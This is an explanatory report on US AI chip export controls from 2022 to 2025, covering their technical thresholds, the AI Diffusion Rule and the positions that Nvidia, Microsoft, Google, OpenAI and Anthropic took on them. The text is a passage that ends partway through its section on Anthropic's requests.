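# What Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia asked of US AI chip export policy, 2023 to 2025

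## The chip rules from October 2022 to May 2025

Companies train and run large AI models on advanced AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for several months. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has used this lead to hold back China's military and AI industry by limiting which chips may go to which countries.

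The first set of chip export limits, in October 2022, covered China. A second set, in October 2023, closed gaps in the first and reached more countries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia all told the government what they wanted from these controls. How much a company was asking for depends on what the rules already allowed, and the rules consist largely of numerical limits on chip speed and quantity that vary by country.

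### Licences, interim rules and comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its main instrument is the export licence, which is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a given destination or buyer. BIS keeps a list that describes controlled items by their technical features and specifies which destinations require a licence for each item. The exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends largely on the review policy that BIS announces in advance, which may be a presumption of approval or a presumption of denial. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying if the shipment meets set conditions.

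These powers cover even chips that never enter the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of the period, but US jurisdiction extends to foreign-made chips that are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued all three chip rules as interim final rules. A US agency usually publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before issuing a final version, but with an interim final rule it adopts the rule first, then collects comments and may amend it. BIS defended this practice against complaints from industry in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the October 2023 controls. It wrote that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

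So a company that comments on one of these rules is asking the government to change something it has already adopted. Anyone may file a comment, and BIS posts it online. A company may also submit confidential business information, which is left out of the public version. BIS also consults industry less publicly, through technical advisory committees that include industry experts, and it did so before the October 2022 rule. It then received 43 public comments on that rule and answered them under 78 headings. Readers can often tell from the answers which arguments persuaded BIS, but not who made them, because BIS attributes each point only to "a commenter" or "some commenters".

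### October 2022: two conditions and one country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on 7 October 2022, and the part on chips took effect two weeks later. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be 4,800 or more. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number; shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, either of which exactly meets the 4,800 threshold.

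The H100 met both conditions. NVIDIA's datasheet (2024) lists a connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second for the main version and 600 for the plug-in card version.

Most licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. The same document restricted equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even where the goods were outside American jurisdiction. BIS justified these rules by citing military uses: weapons design (including nuclear weapons), faster battlefield decisions and intelligence collection. It also cited surveillance of China's own citizens. BIS applied a softer policy to factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies, reviewing their equipment case by case.

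The October 2022 rule had two gaps. It controlled a chip only if both its arithmetic power and its connection speed reached set thresholds, so a designer could keep all the arithmetic power and escape the control by holding the connection speed just under 600 gigabytes per second. The chip licence requirement also applied to shipments to China, so a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS acknowledged both gaps a year later. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models, and it cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

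### October 2023: total processing performance and density

BIS announced the tightened controls on 17 October 2023. They took effect on 17 November, with comments due by 18 December. BIS dropped connection speed from the test and replaced the old formula with two other measures.

The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third at its theoretical peak. AI models consist very largely of such steps. The formula has a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Chip makers already count this way in their datasheets, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip has different speeds at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest resulting TPP.

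One adjustment matters for the H100. Nvidia advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in the data, and BIS counts only the speed without it. A datasheet from NVIDIA gives the main version of the H100 as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, and the company's footnote to the 2024 edition explains that the figure without sparsity is half as high. That leaves about 989 trillion:

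989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is practically the same. TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that a maker cannot change its chip's score by choosing which speed to quote.

Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

By this measure it has 15 per cent of the H100's power.

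BIS's other new measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only the logic parts made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. Without it, a buyer could have joined many small chips, each under the limit, into something as powerful as the barred chips. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA H100*, a hardware reference page, lists the H100's silicon as 814 square millimetres, which works out to a density of about 19.4. The H20 belongs to the same generation, and if its silicon has the same area, its density is about 2.9.

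The two measures combine into four thresholds for data-centre chips. Chips that met either of the first two needed a licence for export to China, with a presumption of denial. For chips that met either of the other two, the exporter only had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object.

| October 2023 threshold | Consequence for China | The H20 (TPP 2,368; density about 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Under, by half |
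| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Under on density |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification | Under on TPP, by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification | Under on density |

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just over one per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is also below the limit, by a somewhat larger margin. At that TPP, a silicon area of 740 square millimetres or less would have raised the density to at least 3.2 and put the chip in the notification band. Nvidia could therefore legally sell Chinese data centres a large chip with much of its speed held back, and these thresholds did not require it to tell BIS about the sale.

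Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data. Bandwidth strongly affects how fast a trained model answers users, so one chip can be much more useful than another with the same TPP.

BIS set looser rules for chips designed for gaming and other uses outside data centres. The control did not cover those below 4,800 TPP, and exporters only had to notify BIS about the more powerful ones.

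BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because it feared diversion, the movement of controlled chips from a permitted buyer to a barred one. Applications for most of the added countries carried a presumption of approval. Applications for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo carried a presumption of denial, which also applied to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operated. This made it harder for Chinese firms to obtain the chips through subsidiaries in third countries.

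BIS also asked for comment on the renting of computing power over the internet, which it had not yet regulated. It asked whether cloud providers should have to check who their customers were. Of the five companies, this question most directly concerned Microsoft and Google.

### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

Both earlier rules were based on a judgement that even small numbers of advanced chips were dangerous in certain hands. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also raised a concern about large numbers of chips almost anywhere, because a country with a big enough cluster could train a frontier model, and the chips or the model might then leak to China. BIS therefore required a licence for the most powerful class of chips, which includes the H100, whatever the destination, but made exceptions.

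The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, the day comments closed, and they had until January 2026 to meet a few security requirements for data centres. BIS presented the delay, which was generous for an interim final rule, as a chance for industry to study the rule and respond before it had practical force.

#### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries into three groups. Lawyers soon called them tiers, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and the name became common, though the rule's text does not use it.

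Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies both located and headquartered in Tier 1 countries could buy chips without a licence after certifying, among other things, that they would not pass them on to outsiders. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and the existing near-ban continued for all of them.

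Tier 2 covered all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included India, Poland, Switzerland and Israel. The October 2023 controls had required no licence to export chips to most Tier 2 countries, so the change was sharpest for them.

#### Caps and exceptions in H100s

BIS wrote its limits in TPP, which few people can picture. Dividing by 15,824 turns them into H100s.

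| Limit for Tier 2 | TPP | H100 chips, about |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap, doubled by agreement between governments | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Authorised company, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
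| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The results are so round that BIS very probably started from numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same limits would have allowed fewer of them.

The small-order exception let a Tier 2 buyer receive up to about 1,700 H100s in a calendar year without a licence. The limit covered the buyer's purchases from all sellers combined. A university or an ordinary company would seldom have needed more than that. The buyer had to certify that it was still below the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s. Sales through distributors did not qualify.

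Above that level, a Tier 2 buyer needed a licence, with a presumption of approval until its country reached the cap and a policy of denial afterwards. BIS described the cap in one passage as a cumulative total for the whole period to the end of 2027, but in another it proposed to add up the licences of "a given calendar year", which left the counting period unclear. Either way, only licensed chips counted, so small orders and chips that went to authorised data-centre companies were excluded. The cap also did not bind companies headquartered in Tier 1 that wanted to build in a Tier 2 country, because their licence applications carried a presumption of approval.

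BIS chose these sizes with the training of frontier models in mind. It regarded 10^26 operations as the mark of the next generation of models. At their theoretical peak, which no real training run reaches, 1,700 H100s would need nearly two years to perform that many 16-bit operations. A country's full 50,000 would need just over three weeks if a single owner held them all in one cluster. The small-order exception therefore kept a buyer far from being able to train a frontier model. The country cap did so only if the chips were spread among several owners or if frontier training runs kept growing, and BIS expected leading developers to increase their computing power several times over each year.

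#### Authorised data-centre companies

Companies could import larger volumes by becoming what BIS called validated end users, which accept security and reporting conditions and can then import chips without a licence for each order. One of the two kinds, the national authorisation, was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3. It allowed each holder the rising quantities in the table's last four rows, with a separate limit for each country. BIS set those quantities about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size of cluster it thought a developer would need for the most advanced models.

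The universal authorisation was for companies headquartered in Tier 1. It let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 with a single approval, provided they gave 180 days' notice of each new site. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

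An American cloud company that held this authorisation and owned one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one country. To use the full 250,000, it would have to build in at least four Tier 2 countries, since three could hold only 210,000. It could place 70,000 chips in India, for example, even though India's cap is 50,000, because these chips would not count against that cap.

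The percentage caps limited growth. If the company already had its maximum of 70,000 chips in India and a customer there wanted 7,000 more, it would first have to own 1.1 million chips in total. Every 7,000 chips added in India therefore required another 93,000 elsewhere, mostly at home or in allied countries. A smaller cloud company with 100,000 H100s could place only 7,000 in India in total. The arrangement favoured larger companies and drew investment towards the United States. It also gave the largest American cloud companies a route into Tier 2 markets that local buyers could match only by winning a national authorisation of their own.

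#### Model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule was also the first of the three to control AI models themselves. BIS required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Weights are the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and a stolen copy can be sent anywhere in the world within moments.

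Published ("open") weights stayed free of export controls, as did unpublished weights of models no more capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. BIS would review license applications for destinations outside Tier 1 with a presumption of denial. But a developer could store its weights with companies from Tier 1 countries, in any location outside Tier 3, if the storage met security standards. BIS put no new restriction on access to models through apps or programming interfaces, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic reach nearly all their customers.

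A cloud provider that trained a model of this size for a company from outside Tier 1 also had to treat the job as a warning sign and ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad.

### May 2025: a rule without enforcement

Companies never had to comply with the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule or the requirements due to begin on 15 May. It also promised a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register and said that a replacement would follow later.

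A promise not to enforce a rule is weaker than a repeal, because the rule stays in the regulations until the agency removes it. But the worldwide licence requirement, the caps, the location limits and the control on weights were immediately lifted in practice, before anyone had to comply with them. The October 2023 controls stayed in force, so a buyer in India or Poland again needed no chip licence, a buyer in Saudi Arabia still needed one, and China remained under the presumption of denial.

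TPP also remained in use. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some chips below 21,000 TPP to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

### What the rules meant for each of the five companies

Nvidia designs chips, has TSMC make them, and sells them to cloud companies, AI developers and governments. A licence requirement or cap on sales to any country therefore directly costs it revenue. The October controls stopped it from selling its best products in China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped sales to many of its other foreign customers.

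Microsoft and Google buy AI chips in very large numbers, install them in their own data centres around the world and rent out the computing power. Both also build AI models. Google also designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit, a type of chip that BIS names as covered by its controls. The AI Diffusion Rule's location limits and paperwork would have restrained both companies' foreign expansion, but its caps would also have held back their local competitors in the same countries.

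OpenAI and Anthropic mainly buy computing power, much of it from the cloud companies, and sell access to the models they train with it. They lose no chip sales when the government bars a buyer. If anything, they gain, because a Chinese developer without H100s is a weaker rival and chips that cannot be exported may be easier to get in the US. The control on model weights affected them more directly, but mostly in where and how securely they could store their models. Both companies also have ties to their suppliers, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic.

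If the companies followed only their commercial interests, Nvidia could thus be expected to oppose nearly every limit, Microsoft and Google to seek freedom for their own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic to be comfortable with strict controls on China. A company whose requests match this pattern may still be right, but the requests alone do not show whether it would have made them against its own interest. This applies to Anthropic's support for controls as much as to Nvidia's opposition.

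Different kinds of evidence can settle different questions. Public statements show the position a company wants people to know about. Written submissions to the government are more exact and commit the company to a particular request. Company accounts are the better guide to the money at stake, because the law punishes misleading investors. Lobbying records give sums and subjects but rarely the side a company took. Deals and product designs show what a company did when a rule restricted it. Independent studies can test factual claims, such as how many chips smugglers move or how good Chinese substitutes are. Policy outcomes show who got what they asked for, but not whether their requests made the difference.

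## Comments and reactions to the October 2023 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) moved the deadline for comments on the October 2023 controls from 18 December 2023 to 17 January 2024. The official entry for the rule, published in the Federal Register (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), showed 41 comments by mid-February 2024 but not who sent them. No comment from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Nvidia has been found, though the 41 may include comments from one or more of these companies. Most of the public evidence of what the companies wanted from this rule therefore comes from trade associations.

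A trade association's comment is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own comment. Staff write it to suit the whole membership, which often includes direct competitors, and a member that disagrees can keep quiet. BSA (2023), a lobby group for makers of business software, lists Microsoft as a member but none of the other four companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) does not list its members in its comment, but it says they account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue. Nvidia is too large to fall in the remainder, so it must be a member. No association visibly spoke for OpenAI or Anthropic.

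### What BIS asked

The Bureau of Industry and Security ended its explanation of the rule with seven questions. Several were about wording, such as how an exporter should establish where a buyer has its headquarters. But the answers to the questions on cloud computing and on chips with built-in limits could have considerably changed the scope of the controls.

A Chinese company barred from buying an H100 can rent time on one in somebody else's data centre. BIS asked what further rules might be needed when a customer wants to train a large model with worrying capabilities. It mentioned the number of parameters, the computation used in training and the amount of training data as possible measures. It also asked cloud providers whether they could comply with such rules and how they would recognise a customer developing such a model.

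BIS also invited designs for AI chips that could not form large clusters, and said it could exempt such chips from the controls. In its example, up to 256 AI chips would work together, but the group could exchange data with anything outside it at only 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 for a single H100. A buyer could train small and medium-sized models, but could not combine many groups to train a frontier model.

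### Requests from the chip industry

Chips with built-in limits might have let Nvidia sell more powerful products in China, but the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign buyers would worry about privacy, suspect the US government of monitoring the chips, and avoid American products. It added that the industry ships over a trillion chips a year, which it thought such mechanisms could hardly track. The worry about buyers is plausible. The tracking objection is weak because BIS was asking about AI chips, a tiny part of that trillion, and its example limited the speed of a connection without tracking anything.

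The association accepted the need to protect national security and did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule. Most of its 21-page submission deals with definitions, forms and procedure, but some of the technical requests would have made a large difference.

One of them concerned small, dense chips. The association wanted BIS to require only a notification for data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the rule barred from China because of their density. It saw no logical reason for density to prevent this. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 500 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 8, above the limit of 5.92. The rule barred such a chip, but under the association's proposal the exporter would only have had to notify BIS. Four of these chips together have slightly more processing performance than an H100. BIS had introduced the density limit to stop buyers from combining small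 chips in this way, and the association did not address that reason.

BIS had extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The association also wanted a company to count as headquartered in China only if it was organised under Chinese law, which exporters could easily check. But Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have parent companies registered in the Cayman Islands. Taken literally, the association's test would have let their subsidiaries outside China buy the barred chips again.

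The association also asked for an exemption for chips sold from stock to the general public, which would have helped sellers of powerful gaming cards, including Nvidia. It wanted a single review and later reports in place of repeated notifications, of which BIS expected about 3,000 a year. The association's members also included Nvidia's rivals, and not every request served Nvidia in particular. It asked BIS to speed up licences for competitors' comparable products whenever BIS licensed one company's product.

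Much of the comment rests on the substitution claim, which is that buyers refused American chips will buy Chinese ones instead. The association said China accounted for 35 per cent of American chip sales in 2022. That figure covers all kinds of chips, most of which the rule did not affect. The association also argued that foreign revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead, and it wanted allies to adopt the same controls because otherwise their companies would pick up the lost sales. As evidence of Chinese progress, it cited an advanced Chinese-made chip from Huawei and a market analysis which found that local suppliers won 47 per cent of Chinese chip factories' equipment tenders between January and August 2023. Neither shows Chinese AI chips replacing Nvidia's, since the Huawei chip went into a phone and the tenders were for machinery.

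The association's most careful version of the claim is about how low to set the thresholds, and it is compatible with a ban on chips like the H100. The association argued that if the United States bars only the most advanced products, a Chinese competitor has a small market to win and must spend heavily to keep up as the technology advances. If weaker products are barred as well, the competitor gains a market large enough to pay for its development.

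The associations defended one part of the rule, BIS's exemption of "deemed exports" from the chip controls. American law can treat giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's home country. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to keep and widen the exemption, and BSA warned that without it, Chinese engineers would stay in China or go back there.

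### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

The Semiconductor Industry Association expressly left the cloud question unanswered. BSA's answer is the closest on record to a Microsoft position on the October 2023 controls. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that a company renting out computing power is not exporting, because it does not send the user any chip or software. BSA urged BIS to stand by these opinions and strongly advised it against cutting off remote access for whole countries. It argued that a cutoff would lead customers in China to use Chinese cloud companies and might speed up China's development of its own AI chips.

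BSA conceded that controls might be justified when military users, or organisations on BIS's Entity List of foreign parties under special restrictions, used advanced chips for military purposes. It wanted BIS to name every organisation of concern. A list suits cloud companies because they can check customers against it automatically, but it will not include newly founded front companies. BSA acknowledged that the treatment of subsidiaries would need thought.

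SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) raises a more practical objection. The association represents over 400 companies, which the comment does not name. SIIA argued that cloud providers cannot see what their customers are running, because the content is encrypted and customers regard their training methods as trade secrets. It concluded that any duty to report should fall on the customer, and that any rule for American cloud companies should also bind their foreign competitors.

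This is a strong objection to two of BIS's yardsticks. A provider that cannot look inside a customer's work cannot count the model's parameters or measure its training data. But it does know how many chips the customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them, and that puts a ceiling on the computation. With 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at their theoretical peak, a customer could perform this many 16-bit operations:

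10,000 × 989 trillion × 7.776 million ≈ 7.7 × 10^25

The provider could not tell from this figure whether the customer was training a model or running one for users, but it could report that the customer had rented enough chips to train a large model.

Self-interest does not fully explain the opposition to cloud controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also advised BIS against controls on American companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers. It considered Chinese cloud companies' data centres outside China the greater danger, and pointed out that the rule already covered these through its headquarters provision, which the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted to narrow.

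Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (2024) described Chinese organisations reaching restricted chips through American cloud services. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that Congress should have closed this loophole long before. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill in April 2024 to give the Commerce Department power over remote access.

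### Identifying foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign customer used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to verify who their foreign customers were. The proposal covered customers from any foreign country and did not in itself stop them from renting computing power, so it was not an export control. But it raised the same practical question of what a cloud company can know about its customers, and Microsoft addressed that question in its own name.

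Fred Humphries, Microsoft's vice-president for US government affairs, said publicly that the company welcomed customer-identification and cybersecurity requirements for AI infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *US Wants Cloud Giants To Snitch On Foreign Clients*. The company's written comment of 29 April was more reserved. Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and to reduce the information that providers must gather, according to Friedman (2024) in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. A company can consistently support customer checks and object to a particular form of them, but the filing was less favourable than Humphries's statement would have led readers to expect.

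Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* reports that Microsoft and Google Cloud both asked the Commerce Department to retreat from an earlier version of the plan, which went back to the first Trump administration. They argued that their existing safeguards already met the government's aims. They probably made this request in 2021, before any of the chip controls. In the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and other trade associations wrote to the department about the 2024 proposal on behalf of their member companies. Google belongs to CCIA, but a joint letter does not show what Google itself wanted.

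The proposal drew nearly 500 comments, Friedman reported, about twelve times the Federal Register's count for the chip rule. Amazon Web Services also filed a comment in its own name. Cloud companies evidently comment publicly when a rule would give them new duties towards their customers.

### What the chief executives said

Nvidia gave its strongest public warnings before BIS issued the October 2023 controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that the chip war with China could do enormous damage to American technology companies. He said that no other market could replace China and that the Chinese would build what they could not buy. In June, Nvidia warned that wider controls could permanently damage its chip sales in China (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

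After the rule came out, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was so strong. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that the company gave the same assurance a few days later, when the government brought the licence requirement forward. The warnings were about the long run and the filings about the coming months, so both may have been true, but neither contains a request to change a particular part of the rule.

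TechPowerUp's *United States Ease Stance on NVIDIA AI Chip Exports to China* (2023) reported that Huang spoke directly in December with the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had earlier criticised Nvidia sharply for redesigning chips to stay within the limits. Raimondo then said that Nvidia could sell some AI chips to commercial customers in China. TechPowerUp described this as a softening, although the rule had always allowed sales of chips below its thresholds.

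Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sold no chips, supported limits on chips in principle before the October 2023 controls. His first recommendation in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to chips and stored models, to preserve the American lead and keep the technology from bad actors. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies block or delay adversaries' access to chips. Neither text discusses total processing performance (TPP), performance density or cloud rental.

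In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models, which would regulate AI developers rather than chip exporters. He also said at the hearing that OpenAI was short of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, so the company may have had a commercial reason not to object to fewer being exported. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, Altman called for clarity about how the United States would apply export controls to the worldwide construction of AI data centres, a request compatible with either looser or stricter controls.

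### Reading the silences

Fortune (2024) noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not immediately respond to questions about the January 2024 proposal, but the questions reached them outside normal American working hours, so their silence means very little.

OpenAI and Anthropic neither exported chips nor rented out computing power, so the October 2023 controls gave them few new duties. They may have agreed with the rule or thought a comment wasn't worth the effort. Nvidia had the most at stake of the five companies, and indifference is the least likely explanation for its lack of a known filing. It had other ways to make its case, through an industry association and through its chief executive, who could speak to the Commerce Secretary. For Microsoft, the record includes BSA's comment and the company's own later filing on customer identification. Google's view of the October 2023 controls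 is unknown because the record is so thin.

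## Public statements and testimony on the AI Diffusion Rule

Trade associations made most of the public statements on the October 2023 controls. Between January and May 2025, Nvidia, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all argued about chip exports in their own names. More was at stake because the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted chip sales to about 120 countries, and exports to most of them had not needed a licence before. The companies also had a new administration to persuade, as President Trump took office on 20 January, a week after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, and could keep, change or drop it.

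### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia responded on 13 January, the day BIS released the rule. In a statement on the company's blog, Ned Finkle, its vice-president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and predicted that it would harm innovation and growth worldwide. He argued that AI had become ordinary computing, used in hospitals, farms, factories and schools, and that the government had wisely never tried to direct how companies design and sell ordinary computers. He said the new rule would do so and would weaken the competition that had put American companies ahead. He asked for "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership" but did not request a change to any particular provision.

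The tone was new for Nvidia, which had usually stayed out of policy debates or left them to trade associations, according to Goldman (2025) in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*. When the Biden administration restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in early December 2024, Jensen Huang said only that interactions with the administration had "been great". Nvidia probably responded differently this time because its own sales were at risk. It does not make chipmaking equipment, but it had more than 80 per cent of the market for GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* (2025) expected it to suffer more than any other company. Investors seem to have agreed, since Nvidia's shares were down about 5 per cent on the morning of the announcement, while those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon were down about 1 per cent, according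 to Freifeld (2025) in *US tightens its grip on AI chip flows across the globe*.

#### The claim about gaming PCs

Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". Freifeld reported for Reuters the same day that the restrictions did not apply to gaming chips, and Notebookcheck, a computer-hardware site, also mentioned exceptions for them. Most readers would take Finkle's statement to mean that BIS was about to restrict gaming computer sales.

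The most powerful gaming cards exceed the threshold of 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP), which puts them in the same legal category as data-centre chips. BIS extended the licence requirement for that category to the whole world. That change alone would have applied to the cards, but BIS also widened an existing licence exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which covers, among other things, powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that the exception now applied to every destination, except for buyers located or headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent company was. Akin (2025), another law firm, also listed the wider exception among the rule's main changes. A shop in India or Poland could therefore have kept importing gaming cards without a licence. For buyers linked to China, the older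 notification procedure remained, and BIS wanted more information from exporters who used it.

Nvidia's sentence was true in a narrow sense. The strongest gaming cards stayed on the control list, so their exporters relied on an exception and had to meet its conditions, and data-centre chips share much of their underlying design with gaming chips. But the sentence was misleading about what the rule would have meant for people who buy gaming PCs.

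#### The claim that the rule brought no security gain

Finkle also wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", but offered no evidence. Diversion through third countries was already a known problem. Goldman pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* report of July 2024 on an underground network that brought Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore. The rule put Singapore in Tier 2, where a cap would have limited how many chips could be diverted. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the RAND Corporation, said that the rule would protect American security interests and still let companies compete abroad (Swanson, 2025, *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.’s Global Spread*). When Microsoft turned against the caps in February, it still wrote that the security conditions would help to reduce diversion to China.

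Nvidia could more easily have defended the claim that the rule's security benefits were too small to outweigh its drawbacks. Critics with quite different interests made versions of that argument.

Finkle's complaint about procedure is also only partly fair. He wrote that officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". BIS did adopt the rule without first publishing a proposal, but it had adopted the two earlier chip rules the same way. Oracle, a data-centre company, knew enough about the plan to attack it earlier in January. Export rules do not normally need a vote in Congress, because Congress gave the executive branch the power to make them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

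### Two appeals to the first Trump administration

Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI by letting companies "compete and win on merit". A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the same administration in arguing for strict controls. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that the controls on chip sales to China "began during the first Trump term" and had only expanded under Biden. Matt Pottinger had been Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021.

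Both accounts are selective. The Biden administration introduced the first controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, so Amodei and Pottinger must have had earlier measures in mind, such as the restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Nvidia left out those restrictions, which hardly fit its picture of a government that relied on competition. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser when Pottinger was deputy, gave the fight with Huawei the most prominent place in American Global Strategies' *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (2025), crediting Trump with defeating China's bid to control the world market for 5G networks. Trump's first administration combined lighter regulation at home with a campaign against Huawei, so either side could cite it as a precedent.

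Nvidia and Anthropic cited the same precedent because both were addressing the incoming administration, which would decide what happened to the rule. Companies choose public arguments they expect their audience to like. In private meetings, they may ask for something narrower, discuss particular customers, or give up one request to win another.

Anthropic changed its emphasis again once the rule was gone, though its earlier and later statements are compatible. In January, Amodei and Pottinger had written that the controls, including those Biden added, appeared to have been effective. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Republican-led Senate committee, faulted the Biden administration for not acting decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead.

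#### What Amodei and Pottinger asked for

The requests in the January article closely resemble the rule BIS issued a week later. Amodei and Pottinger warned that Chinese companies were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import advanced chips. They wanted such countries to receive American chips only for data centres that met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. They did not mention a cap for each country.

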